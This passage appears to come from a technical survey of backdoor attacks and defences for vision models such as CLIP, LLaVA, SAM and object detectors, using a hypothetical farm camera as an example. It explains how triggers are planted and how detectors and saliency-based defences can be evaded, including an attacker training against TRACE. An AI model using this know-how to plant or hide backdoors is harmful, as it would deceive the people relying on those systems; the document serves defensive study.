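*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of size by masking the picture gradually. It divides the picture into 256 squares and masks them one after another in random order until three quarters are hidden, computing an embedding at each step. The embedding of a clean picture changes gradually as details disappear, but that of a triggered picture hardly changes at first, because the trigger determines it almost entirely. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger to disable it, the embedding jumps to one based on the rest of the picture.

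To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS measures the average distance between the first five embeddings, multiplies it by a constant (50 for large models such as CLIP), and uses the result as the radius for grouping the whole sequence. If the first five embeddings of a triggered picture are 0.001 apart on average, the radius is 0.05, and a jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two groups. If those of a clean picture are 0.01 apart, the radius is 0.5, and the whole sequence stays in one group. BackdoorIDS flags any picture with more than one group.

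| Attack and model | Triggered pictures caught (%) | Clean pictures flagged (%) | ASR before and after (%) | Clean accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8 | 17.4 | 99.5 → 4.5 | 79.1 → 65.7 |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 82.8 | 19.2 | 83.1 → 7.6 | 75.0 → 56.0 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 28.4 | 99.6 → 6.9 | 57.5 → 42.5 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with vision transformer | 95.8 | 25.8 | 100.0 → 4.1 | 61.4 → 46.9 |
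| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0 | 23.8 | 99.0 → 3.0 | 85.3 → 68.7 (caption score) |

BadVision is the most relevant attack here, because its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture. BackdoorIDS caught 97 of 100 such pictures, while a rival detector, DeDe, caught 7. BackdoorIDS doesn't require the trigger's location or size, so it might also work against a striped wall. But the natural triggers that Wenger and colleagues tested were much weaker than BadVision's pattern. If the car still influences the embedding somewhat while the wall is visible, the embedding may change too gradually for BackdoorIDS to detect the trigger.

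False alarms are a serious drawback. If 10 of the farm's 10,000 photographs contain the sticker and BackdoorIDS performs as it did with the vision transformer, it will catch nine or ten of them and flag about 2,600 clean ones. Huang and colleagues count every flagged clean picture as an error, which is why clean accuracy fell by 13 to 19 points for the four classifiers. For the vision transformer, a coarser grid of 64 squares reduced the false alarm rate to 6.7% but also lowered the detection rate to 86.4%. Heavy JPEG compression stopped detection altogether for the same model.

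BackdoorIDS also can't repair a picture, because it doesn't locate the trigger. Backdoor Trigger Segmentation is designed to locate it. This is a 2026 method by Xue, Qian and Xu that *Beyond Small Patches* cites as related work. TRIM also checks that the region it finds affects the answer, then removes that region. The TRIM experiments don't include Backdoor Trigger Segmentation, so they don't show which method finds triggers more accurately.

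## Using a second model to tell object from trigger

TRIM and CLIPGuard identify the trigger region from the suspect model's own reactions. A defender can instead compare the model's output with separate evidence about what the picture shows. If the farm's classifier outputs "dog" and an independent model finds no dog, something is wrong, even if nobody knows where the trigger is. How well this works depends on whether the independent evidence is enough to distinguish the attacker's class from the true one, which is harder when the two look alike, as dogs and wolves do.

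### Looking for the umbrella

Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) tried this on CLIP in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. They trained a CLIP model on 3 million captioned web pictures plus 1,500 poisoned ones, each with a coloured patch and "umbrella" as the target label. The model then consistently ranked "umbrella" first for pictures with the patch.

Their check compares three lists of words for each picture. The first, L, contains the objects that CLIP considers most likely. The defender then prompts FastSAM, a faster relative of SAM, with those words. FastSAM draws a box around each object it can find, and the names of these objects form the second list, S. Finally, the defender crops the picture to each box and runs CLIP on the crops, which gives the third list, R. A word is suspicious if it is in L but in neither of the others:

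suspects = L − S − R

For a photograph of a boat with the patch added, L was "umbrella", "boat", "ocean", "river" and "water". FastSAM found all of these except an umbrella. As long as CLIP doesn't output "umbrella" for any of the crops, it is the only suspicious label. Hossain and colleagues call this word a trigger, but it is the name of the target class. The check also doesn't show where the patch is.

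For a photograph of a horse, CLIP listed "field" as well as "umbrella", and FastSAM listed neither. "Field" would remain a false suspect unless CLIP also produced it for one of the crops.

In tests with 500 or 1,000 triggered pictures, the check identified 87.4% to 90.1% of them. Hossain and colleagues don't report how many clean pictures it flags, which matters a great deal when poisoned pictures are rare. If a defender screened all 3 million training pictures, even a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 30,000 clean pictures along with roughly 1,300 poisoned ones.

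Detection was best with the patch in the bottom right corner and worse with it in a random position. Hossain and colleagues give two conflicting explanations, that random patches overlap the background too often and that corner patches avoid the objects. The crops suggest that the second is right. If the patch lies inside the boat's box, CLIP will probably output "umbrella" for the crop of the boat, so "umbrella" is added to R and no longer treated as suspect. The check should therefore work best on triggers well away from any object, as an object cut-out does.

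### Fine-tuning the poisoned model

Hossain and colleagues also look for affected labels, the names of objects that appear alongside the trigger, such as "boat". They count how often each occurs and choose clean pictures for fine-tuning in similar proportions, with a smaller share for other labels. They give no score for how accurately the method identifies these labels. The rule as printed seems to contain a mistake, because it records labels only when "umbrella" is in both R and S, which requires FastSAM to have found an umbrella.

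Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The larger model is the original CLIP, which Hossain and colleagues poisoned by fine-tuning.

| Model | Before poisoning | Poisoned | CleanCLIP | Fine-tuned on chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 400 million pairs | 59.6 / 0.0 | 58.4 / 94.6 | 57.0 / 17.0 | 58.2 / 13.9 |
| CLIP, 3 million pairs | 19.6 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 10.6 | 19.4 / 9.7 |

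The method preserves accuracy well, but an ASR of 10 to 14% is still high with 1,000 classes. CleanCLIP, which also fine-tunes on clean pairs but doesn't choose them by affected label, came within about three points of it. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on clean data, and only a little from the segmentation check. The effect of fine-tuning also varies a lot, since CleanCLIP did far worse in the CLIPGuard experiments.

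Other triggers gave similar results. After fine-tuning, the ASR was between 8.4% and 9.7% for three visible triggers and 12.3% for one that warps the whole picture slightly. With a model trained on only a million pairs, the ASR fell from 78% to zero. Replacing FastSAM with the original SAM made almost no difference to accuracy or ASR, but SAM took about 2 seconds per picture, compared with 40 milliseconds for FastSAM.

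### When the picture really contains an umbrella

This check can still work when the trigger is a natural object, such as a ball. If a tennis ball makes CLIP output "umbrella", the defender prompts FastSAM with "umbrella". Even if FastSAM can recognise the ball, the image contains no umbrella for it to find. The check doesn't depend on the trigger looking strange, which is an advantage over most of the defences described so far.

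The check fails when something in the picture can be taken for the target class. If the trigger is a real umbrella in the background, FastSAM finds it and the two models' outputs agree. The label "umbrella" is then correct for something in the picture but wrong for the main object, and the check doesn't test which object the label describes. An attacker could also get past the check by placing a real umbrella next to a different trigger.

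The farm has a harder version of this problem. When its classifier labels a wolf as a dog, the defender has to prompt the segmentation model with "dog", and the model may well draw a box around the wolf. To avoid this, the segmentation model would have to be better than the farm's classifier at telling wolves from dogs, in which case the farm might as well use it as the classifier.

The second model also has to be free of the same backdoor. Using a separate program doesn't guarantee this, because some segmentation tools that take text prompts use a CLIP model to match words to regions. If that is the same CLIP model the defender is checking, both the tool and the model may detect an umbrella that isn't there.

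### Naming the trigger and the object separately

CLIP can also be the second model instead of the suspect one. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) uses it to inspect training pictures before anyone trains a classifier on them. The method, DBOM, gives each picture a pair of labels, one for the trigger and one for the object, such as "white square, stop sign" or "clean, stop sign". It separates trigger from object by their features rather than by dividing the pixels into foreground and background.

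CLIP's image encoder first turns the picture into a vector, f. DBOM compares f with a set of 20 learned vectors and retrieves the two closest, one of which should represent the trigger and the other the object. It also writes a short text for every possible pair, made of a few learned words adjusted to the picture, the trigger's name and the object's name. CLIP's text encoder turns this into a vector, which DBOM combines with the image features to get a vector g(t, o) for trigger t and object o. The probability of that pair is

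p(t, o) = exp(f · g(t, o)) / Σ exp(f · g(t′, o′))

where the sum runs over all the pairs, and DBOM outputs the most probable one. Because the trigger and the object have separate names, it can score a pair that was not in its training data. It might learn a white square from stop signs and a watermark from speed limits, then recognise the watermark on a stop sign.

DBOM's training includes two terms meant to keep the trigger and object vectors distinct. One is max(0, 0.5 − c), where c is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. As printed, this term does the opposite of what Stein and colleagues intend, because it is zero for similar vectors and grows as they become less alike. The printed formula probably has a sign error, since accuracy was lowest when they removed both terms.

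Stein and colleagues used six artificial triggers and a "clean" category, which make 70 possible pairs with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 301 with the 43 classes of German traffic signs. The table shows DBOM's accuracy in percent.

| | CIFAR-10 | German signs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs seen in training | 96.9 | 92.3 |
| Pairs not seen in training | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| Trigger alone | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| Object alone | 95.2 | 89.2 |

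Oddly, DBOM did better on pairs it had never seen. The two figures for signs have a harmonic mean (a kind of average) of 93.9%, but Stein and colleagues report 87.5%. The seen and unseen figures therefore probably come from different settings of the method, each favouring one group. A defender has to choose a single setting, so should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

In a separate test, Stein and colleagues poisoned 5%, 10% or 15% of the pictures. DBOM found between 95.5% and 98.8% of the poisoned ones. An older method, Deep k-NN, found only 76.2% on CIFAR-10 and 89.1% on the signs at the 5% rate, though it flagged no clean pictures.

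DBOM's own false alarms are harder to judge because the reported figures conflict. With 5% of the signs poisoned, the paper reports that DBOM found 98.5% of the poisoned pictures, that 98.8% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned, and that it classified 98.4% of all pictures correctly. In a set of 10,000 pictures, the first two figures imply about 13 errors, but the third implies about 164. If the extra errors are clean pictures that DBOM flagged, only about 76% of the flagged pictures were poisoned. Even then, discarding every flagged picture would lose less than 2% of the clean data.

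More seriously, Stein and colleagues did not train a classifier on the filtered data, so they report no ASR. If DBOM misses 1.5% of the poisoned signs in that test, about 0.075% of the original training set is still poisoned, which may be enough for some attacks.

Recovering the true object could help with the pictures that DBOM does flag. If a stickered sheep is labelled "dog", the farm could change the label back to "sheep" instead of deleting the picture. The classifier would then learn from the picture that the sticker doesn't mean "dog". On the traffic signs, about one object in nine would get the wrong label. The mistakes that Stein and colleagues show are mostly understandable, such as a cat labelled as a dog or a blurred aeroplane as a bird.

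### Fences that are not in the library

The "unseen" pairs combine known triggers with known objects. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that DBOM needs a library of trigger patterns and doesn't discover entirely new ones. A chain-link fence is not among the six artificial triggers, so DBOM would probably label a poisoned photograph of a wolf behind a fence "clean, wolf". That label describes the scene correctly, but it leaves the poisoned picture in the training set. Adding "fence" to the library would make DBOM flag every photograph with a fence, including unaltered ones.

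The recovered object is a better clue. If the training label is "dog" and DBOM recognises a wolf, the label is suspect whatever the trigger is. The farm could make this comparison without any library, but Stein and colleagues did not test it. The comparison would not catch a clean-label attack. If DBOM identified the farm's animals as accurately as the objects in these tests, it would also flag 5 to 11% of the clean pictures.

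The farm would have to trust that CLIP's encoders, which DBOM leaves unchanged, are free of backdoors and can recognise both the objects and the triggers. Stein and colleagues warn that detection suffers if CLIP fails to recognise either.

### Why context matters more to object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Defences for classifiers generally assume that each picture has a single label. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), this assumption doesn't carry over to detectors. A backdoored detector may report an object that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or misclassify some or all of the objects in a picture.

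Abbasi and colleagues say the usual way to check a detector's input as it arrives is to disturb the image with noise or overlays and see whether the detections stay the same. Clean detections tend to change, while those caused by a trigger tend to persist. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which disturbs the background and the foreground separately.

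A detector can learn to associate an object with its context, which includes the other objects in the picture as well as the scenery. The *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"* reports that about 90% of balls in MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, appear on sports fields. A detector trained on MS-COCO may therefore detect a ball in a kitchen with lower confidence. Changing the background once can alter the confidence of many detections, so a defender has more to compare than with a classifier, which gives a single answer.

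Zhang and colleagues used SAM to cut out a person, a dog and a trigger that three detectors had learned to report as a person. They pasted each onto ten backgrounds and ran the detectors on the resulting images. Confidence in the real person and the dog varied a lot with the background, but confidence in the trigger stayed high. They attribute this to the attacker having placed the trigger in many different scenes in training, so the detectors never associated it with a particular one. If a trigger sticker had always appeared on the same fence, the detectors' confidence in it might depend more on the background.

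The experiment also shows a risk in replacing backgrounds as a defence. If a segmentation model treats the trigger as an object and keeps it, the trigger can still work whatever the new background is.

### The two consistency values

Cutting out every object would be slow, so TRACE faintly blends a series of other backgrounds into the whole picture. Each blended picture is (1 − α)·x + α·δ, where x is the original picture, δ is the added background and α is its opacity, which was 0.15 in one test. For each detected object, TRACE records the confidence with each background and computes the variance, a measure of how much the values spread around their average.

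Suppose a real wolf gets confidence scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 with five backgrounds, for a variance of 0.04. A trigger that the detector reports as a dog might get 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.94, for a variance of 0.0002. The first consistency value, C, is the lowest variance of any object in the picture, so a single trigger is enough to make C small.

Some real objects, such as stop signs, look much the same everywhere, and a detector recognises them in almost any setting, so the test could flag them as triggers. TRACE therefore compares each detected object with a reference picture of its supposed class and ignores those that match well. A trigger reported as a person doesn't look like the reference person, so it remains in the test.

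C can't reveal a trigger that makes objects vanish, because there may be no detection to measure. To find such triggers, TRACE pastes a small stop sign at many positions in the image. In a clean image, the detector recognises the stop sign almost everywhere. Near a trigger that hides objects, its confidence drops sharply. When the stop sign covers the trigger completely, confidence recovers, and the hidden objects may reappear. The second value, F, measures how much the results vary between positions, including any new detections.

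A triggered picture should have a low C, a high F, or both. The final score is

score = σ(F) − σ(C), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

TRACE flags the picture if the score exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting, so each picture requires about 80 runs of the detector.

### Detection results

The table shows results for YOLOv5, a fast and widely used detector, on MS-COCO. As before, F1 accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered picture is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detector Cleanse is an earlier defence for detectors. According to Zhang and colleagues, it requires knowing what the attack does.

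| What the attack does | TRACE, F1 | TRACE, AUROC | Detector Cleanse, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a false object appear | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.650 |
| Hides nearby objects of one class | 0.865 | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Changes the class of nearby objects | 0.922 | 0.932 | 0.590 |
| Changes the class of all objects | 0.845 | 0.924 | 0.608 |
| Hides nearby objects of any class | 0.837 | 0.868 | 0.669 |
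| Hides all objects | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.730 |
| Hides objects when two ordinary things appear together | 0.798 | 0.817 | 0.662 |

TRACE was clearly better in every row, but these figures could still mean many false alarms. If half the test pictures contained a trigger, and TRACE caught 80% of those and was right in 80% of its alarms, it would flag one clean picture in five, or about 2,000 false alarms in the farm's 10,000 photographs.

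The last row comes closest to testing a real background object as the trigger. The attacker leaves the training pictures alone and changes only their annotations, so that the detector misses certain objects when, for example, a person and an umbrella are in the same picture. According to the supplement, TRACE performs significantly worse on this attack. Its AUROC was only 0.750 with Faster R-CNN, another common detector. Other defences did worse, including SCALE-UP, which scored 0.367 with YOLOv5, below chance.

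This drop makes sense because the umbrella is a real object that the detector correctly recognises. Its confidence should vary with the background like that of any other object, so C gives no warning. F may still help if the pasted stop sign covers the umbrella and the missing objects return. A striped wall would be harder to detect, because a small stop sign can't cover it.

TRACE gets its separate evidence from public pictures and doesn't need a second trained model. The defender has to trust that the backgrounds don't contain the trigger and that the reference pictures show the right objects. The detector must also recognise some object that looks the same everywhere. The farm's detector may recognise only animals, and a sheep would work less well than a stop sign because sheep vary more in appearance.

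### Attackers who train against the check

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how TRACE works and controls the detector's training. The attacker adds a penalty that pushes C and F towards the same values for clean and triggered pictures. They conclude that TRACE resists the attack, because a penalty strong enough to evade detection makes the backdoor less reliable.

Their figures are less reassuring for the attack that hides nearby objects of one class. At a moderate penalty, TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.576, barely better than guessing, while the backdoor still worked 75.2% of the time. An attacker who needs to hide one person from one camera might accept that success rate. The supplier of a finished detector could use this method, but someone who can only add poisoned pictures to a training set could not.

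A newer defence relies on triggers being fragile. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes many damaged copies of a picture with noise, blur and artificial snow, repairs them with a diffusion model, and keeps the detections on which most copies agree. In its experiments, some kinds of damage disabled the trigger and others hardly affected it, but real objects became harder to detect at a similar rate under all of them. This is compatible with TRACE's results, since blurring can destroy a fine pattern that a faint background leaves intact.

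In one test on MS-COCO, an attack that changed the objects' classes reduced the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, to 0.4%. ODPure raised it to 52.0% and lowered the ASR to 1.5%. Unlike TRACE, ODPure lets the system keep using the picture. But a real umbrella should survive blur and snow about as well as any other object, so ODPure would probably preserve it too.

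## When the mask or the saliency map is itself attacked

Most of the defences described so far assume that nobody has tampered with the mask or the saliency map. But segmentation models can have backdoors too, and whoever trains a classifier can train it to produce false saliency maps.

Ordinary mask errors also occur on clean photographs, so a defender can estimate how common they are by checking a sample. The same check doesn't detect a backdoored segmentation model, because the model produces good masks until the trigger appears.

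### What a false mask does to a cut-out

A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a class, such as "car" or "road". In a backdoor attack on such a model, the trigger makes it label pixels of one class, the victim class, as another. The ASR is then usually measured over pixels rather than images, as the share of the victim class's pixels that get the wrong label.

Suppose a sticker on the farm's fence makes the segmentation model label a wolf as grass. The cut-out then removes the wolf, and the classifier receives only the fill, so it gives the same answer for every such picture. The attacker can't choose that answer, but the wolf goes unreported. This attack works even if the classifier has no backdoor. The defence creates this weakness, because the sticker would do little harm on a farm that used a clean classifier without the cut-out.

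The opposite error is to label part of the background as an animal. If that part includes the sticker, the sticker stays in the cut-out. This does little harm unless the classifier has a backdoor for the same sticker, which could happen if one supplier provided both models or if both were trained on the same poisoned photographs.

In the earlier calculation, the mask kept the sticker in 8% of triggered pictures, and the ASR after the cut-out was 10.6%. If a backdoor makes the segmentation model keep the sticker in 97% of them, the same formula gives

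0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.95

so the cut-out hardly protects the classifier at all.

### Triggers that change the labels of other pixels

A cut-out keeps a background trigger away from the classifier, but the segmentation model still processes the whole picture. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, showed that a trigger can affect the labels of pixels it doesn't touch. Segmentation models use each pixel's surroundings to classify it, because a grey patch may be road or car depending on what is around it. A trigger elsewhere in the picture can therefore change the pixel's label.

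Lan and colleagues ran their main tests on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The trigger was a small Hello Kitty picture that covered about 0.6% of the image, could appear anywhere except on a car, and made the model label cars as road. They compared three versions of the attack. One placed the trigger at random in the training pictures, one placed it close to the cars, and one also altered the training labels so that the model relied more on distant parts of the picture. The table gives the ASR in percent for DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network, with 5% of the training pictures poisoned. Distances are in pixels, and the images are 1,024 pixels wide.

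| Version of the attack | 0–60 | 60–90 | 90–120 | 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Close to the cars | 82.5 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| More reliance on distant pixels | 92.5 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

These results show that a gap between the trigger and the object gives the segmentation model little protection, even though it makes a cut-out easier. The longest distance is only about 15% of the image's width, so the results don't show that a trigger works from anywhere in the scene. The backdoor also barely changed segmentation quality on clean pictures, where mean intersection over union (mIoU) was 73.6% without a backdoor and between 73.1% and 73.3% with one. mIoU, the usual measure of segmentation quality, divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages the result over the classes.

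Lan and colleagues also printed the trigger on a large sheet, placed it outdoors and filmed it. In 265 frames, the attack success rate was between 60% and 64%, so the attack was weaker with a real camera but still worked on most of the car pixels.

Everyday objects can serve as triggers too. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) used a motorcycle cut out of another photograph in the dataset, which made models label cyclists and other riders as road. On Cityscapes, the ASR was between 94.5% and 99.8% across six networks. For one network, the ASR stayed between 89.2% and 95.7% when the motorcycle was moved onto road, pavement, plants or buildings, and a different motorcycle worked almost as well as the original. They also varied the distance from the trigger's training position, but only two test pictures were suitable at one of the distances, so those results are less reliable.

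A detector that looks for unusual frequencies in an image had an AUROC of 0.97 for the Hello Kitty attack but only 0.55, close to guessing, for the motorcycle attack. Retraining on clean data equal in size to 20% of the training set left the motorcycle attack's success rate above 80%.

### Erasing objects and inventing them

*Poisoning the Pixels* presents BADSEG, a family of attacks that can make a model label an object as background, background as an object, or one class of object or background as another. The first two are the errors that matter for a cut-out, and the table shows them on BDD100K, a set of driving photographs, with cars labelled as road and road labelled as cars. All figures are percentages, and mIoU is measured on clean pictures.

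| Network | mIoU, no backdoor | Object to background: ASR | mIoU | Background to object: ASR | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 63.2 | 94.3 | 63.1 | 98.4 | 62.6 |
| PSPNet | 58.9 | 93.3 | 57.8 | 97.8 | 49.8 |
| DeepLabV3 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 57.9 | 95.9 | 58.7 |

Inventing an object worked slightly better than erasing one in all three networks. PSPNet lost nine points on clean pictures in one case, although the paper describes the effect on them as minimal. A buyer who knew how well PSPNet normally performs would probably notice the drop.

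Erasing an object was also harder with the trigger in the background. The ASR was 94.3% with the trigger in the middle of the car, 88.9% at a random point on the car and 70.1% outside it. Background triggers, such as stickers on fences, may therefore be less of a threat, though the attack by Lan and colleagues worked better with the trigger outside the object. The ASR also varied by victim class. With road as the target, it was 94.3% for cars, 75.0% for people and 1.4% for trains, which are rare in the dataset.

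An attacker can limit a backdoor's effect to a single object in the picture, or to objects with a chosen property. In one test, only red cars with the trigger disappeared. A defender who tried a suspected trigger on a few blue cars would see no effect.

None of six existing defences reliably stopped the attacks. Retraining on 10% of the clean data worked best but still left an ASR of 49% to 58%. Pruning neurons had almost no effect. ABL, which tries to separate poisoned from clean data during training, left the ASR at 78% to 91%. The other three, STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix, are meant to detect triggered pictures, but mostly did little better than guessing. *Poisoning the Pixels* attributes their poor results to the small area that such an attack changes. They check for signs that the whole picture is unusual, but most of its pixels still get the right labels.

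### SAM and its video versions

Because SAM's masks have no class names, an attack has to change their shape. *Poisoning the Pixels* tested three such attacks on laboratory photographs. The attack success rates were 91.3% for distorting the mask, 90.8% for erasing it, and 91.7% for creating a mask where there was no object. A cut-out made with a distorted mask could lose part of the object and keep part of the background. The researchers poisoned the models themselves, so the results don't suggest that the SAM released by Meta has a backdoor.

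Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, 2025) studied SAM 2, which follows an object through a video after a user marks it with a point, a box or a mask. They found that just adding poisoned frames to the training data hardly worked. They then developed BadVSFM, in which the attacker controls the training and changes how the model represents triggered frames internally. The table gives the percentage of triggered frames for which SAM 2 returned an empty mask. The trigger was a coloured square in the corner, and the videos came from DAVIS, a standard test set.

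| Training | Point | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Poisoned frames only | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BadVSFM | 93.0 | 92.2 | 48.3 |

The user's prompt seems to give some protection. Zhang and colleagues found that after ordinary poisoning, the model still focused on the marked object rather than the square. Against BadVSFM, a point or box wasn't enough, but a full mask of the object in the first frame roughly halved the attack success rate. A farm with a fixed camera could perhaps provide such a mask, but would need to get it from another source.

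It is unclear why poisoned data alone failed here but succeeded in the SAM tests in *Poisoning the Pixels*. That paper adapted its triggers to the task, and the two studies used different data. Poisoning the data alone therefore doesn't always work, but a defender can't count on it failing.

BadVSFM also worked with a leaf, a traffic cone and a baseball as triggers, with ASRs of 93.7%, 91.3% and 92.2% respectively. These figures are for point prompts only, and the researchers inserted the objects into the frames digitally. The attack weakened when something hid most of the trigger or when the trigger was much smaller, as a distant object would appear.

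If the mask is empty, the cut-out loses the object, but this is easy to notice when the defender has marked an animal and gets nothing back. A false mask of plausible size would be harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues tried to make SAM 2 return a circle in the middle of the frame, but with point prompts the average overlap with that circle was only 42%.

The main risk is a modified copy of a well-known model. Many people adapt SAM 2 for special purposes and publish the result. Zhang and colleagues also planted backdoors in two medical versions. Five defences, including retraining on clean data, left the backdoor in SAM 2 largely intact. A drop in clean performance is a partial warning, but a buyer might reasonably blame it on the adaptation. With point prompts, the attack lowered mIoU from 64.2% to 55.6%, but ordinary poisoning lowered it to 54.8%, so most of the loss probably came from the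 extra training rather than the backdoor.

### False saliency maps

Defences such as SentiNet and Februus use the suspect classifier's own saliency map to find the trigger. Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, showed that whoever trains the classifier can make that map highlight the wrong region when a trigger is present, without changing the predicted class. Their models still gave normal maps for clean images.

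This is possible because training a classifier normally constrains only its answers. Grad-CAM and similar methods compute the map from the network's internal values. Many different sets of internal values lead to the same answer, so an attacker who controls training can choose among them.

Fang and Choromanska tested the attack on chest X-rays and photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The trigger was a colour filter for the birds and a moiré pattern, the faint stripes that appear in photographs of screens, for the X-rays. In one version of the attack, the false map highlighted the border of the picture, where there is rarely an object. With a ResNet-50 trained on the birds and maps from Grad-CAM, the attack produced this false map for 99.8% of triggered pictures, while 99.8% of the maps for clean pictures remained correct. Accuracy on clean pictures was 82.3%, compared with 81.7% for the original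 model. On the X-rays, the attack altered 83.7% of the Grad-CAM maps.

Maps computed directly from the gradient for each pixel were harder to falsify, and this version of the attack had success rates between 43.5% and 79.1% against them. But the researchers set a separate threshold for what counted as a false map for each method, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

A defender who used such a map to choose the foreground would keep the border and discard the bird. The consequences for Februus are less direct, because these triggers didn't change the predicted class and covered the whole picture. Judging from how the two defences work, if an attacker combined a false map with an ordinary backdoor, Februus might paint over the border and leave the sticker. SentiNet would cut out a harmless piece of the border, paste it onto other pictures and find nothing suspicious.

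Neural Cleanse detected none of these models, because their triggers don't change the predicted class. Smoothing the X-rays reduced the success rate of the attack that pushes saliency maps to the border from 83.7% to 17.5%, and slightly lowered accuracy. Smoothing did not remove the colour filter from the bird photographs.

Fang and Choromanska also cite earlier work in which retraining a network, without using any trigger, made its saliency maps misleading for a whole validation set. That attack would be easier to discover, since a defender could see that the maps for ordinary photographs were wrong.

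RISE, the method that Sancdifi uses, should be harder to attack in this way. It uses only the classifier's scores, so rearranging the classifier's internal values doesn't affect it unless the scores change too. An attacker would have to control the scores for many partly hidden copies of each picture. That may be possible, but Fang and Choromanska tested a different attack.

### Repairing the segmentation output

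In *RePAIR*, Brosch and Maag (2026) propose a way to correct a backdoored segmentation model's output without retraining the model. They found that the trigger often changes a pixel's final label much more than it changes the network's internal features. When the model labels a car as road, its internal features for that car may still resemble those for other cars.

They describe the attack as moving probability from the victim class to the target class. Let p be the probabilities the model would give a pixel without the trigger, and let ξ be the amount that the trigger moves. The probabilities with the trigger are then

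q(victim) = p(victim) − ξ

q(target) = p(target) + ξ

Suppose a pixel on the wolf has probabilities of 0.7 for "animal", 0.2 for "grass" and 0.1 for "fence", and the attack moves ξ of the probability from "animal" to "grass". "Grass" becomes more likely than "animal" once ξ exceeds 0.25, half the difference between their original probabilities. If ξ is 0.4, "grass" has a probability of 0.6 and "animal" 0.3, so the pixel disappears from the cut-out.

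RePAIR isn't given p or ξ. It searches a set of unlabelled pictures, some of which may contain the trigger, for a pair of classes where the internal features often suggest one and the final label is the other. It then selects, as references, pictures in which the victim class looks normal. In each new picture, RePAIR finds the pixels whose features and labels disagree, moves their features towards those of the victim class, and corrects the final probabilities if necessary. If it can't find enough reliable reference pictures, it makes no repairs.

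The table gives the ASR in percent before and after the repair on Cityscapes. DeepLabV3+ is a convolutional network, and SegFormer is a transformer.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+ before | After | SegFormer before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, close to the cars | 88.6 | 1.2 | 26.4 | 0.0 |
| Hello Kitty, more reliance on distant pixels | 97.4 | 1.0 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| ConSeg (motorcycle) | 86.2 | 1.5 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
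| OFBA (trigger on the object) | 60.8 | 1.1 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| BADSEG, object to background | 95.5 | 2.4 | 87.4 | 0.0 |
| BADSEG, object to another object | 97.0 | 1.0 | 86.2 | 0.0 |
| BADSEG, background to object | 96.9 | 0.5 | 94.1 | 0.0 |
| BADSEG, background to other background | 96.8 | 7.9 | 95.5 | 0.3 |

Average mIoU on clean pictures rose from 73.3% to 74.5% for DeepLabV3+ and fell from 75.8% to 72.3% for SegFormer. Other defences either failed against some attacks or lowered mIoU much more, as ABL did, to 41.0% and 22.5%. RePAIR did less well on PASCAL VOC, leaving an ASR of between 5.4% and 19.7%. Most pictures in that dataset have one kind of object, and everything else counts as background. It looks more like the farm's photographs than Cityscapes does, so the farm should probably expect results closer to these.

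Everything depends on whether the internal features still show the true class. Brosch and Maag derive a limit on the ASR after the repair, which holds if RePAIR has identified the right pair of classes:

ASR after ≤ ASR before × [η + (1 − η)·ε] + δ

Here η is the share of successfully attacked pixels whose features no longer show the true class, ε is the share of the pixels RePAIR finds but fails to correct, and δ covers any new errors. If the ASR is 90%, η is 5%, ε is 2% and there are no new errors, the limit is 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 6%. If the attack has erased the evidence of the true class from every pixel, η is 1 and the limit stays at 90%.

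BadVSFM could be a difficult case for RePAIR because it deliberately changes the internal features of triggered frames. RePAIR also looks for a pair of named classes, which SAM doesn't have. The main experiments used only DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer, so they don't show that RePAIR would work on SAM.

### Using more than one model

A simpler proposal is to get the segmentation model from a source unconnected to the classifier or its training data. This should prevent one poisoned dataset from corrupting both. The farm could also combine masks from three unrelated models. The table shows what happens if one of them has a backdoor and the other two produce correct masks.

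| Pixels the farm keeps | One model erases the wolf | One model adds the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Those that any model marks as animal | Wolf kept | Sticker kept |
| Those that all three mark | Wolf lost | Sticker removed |
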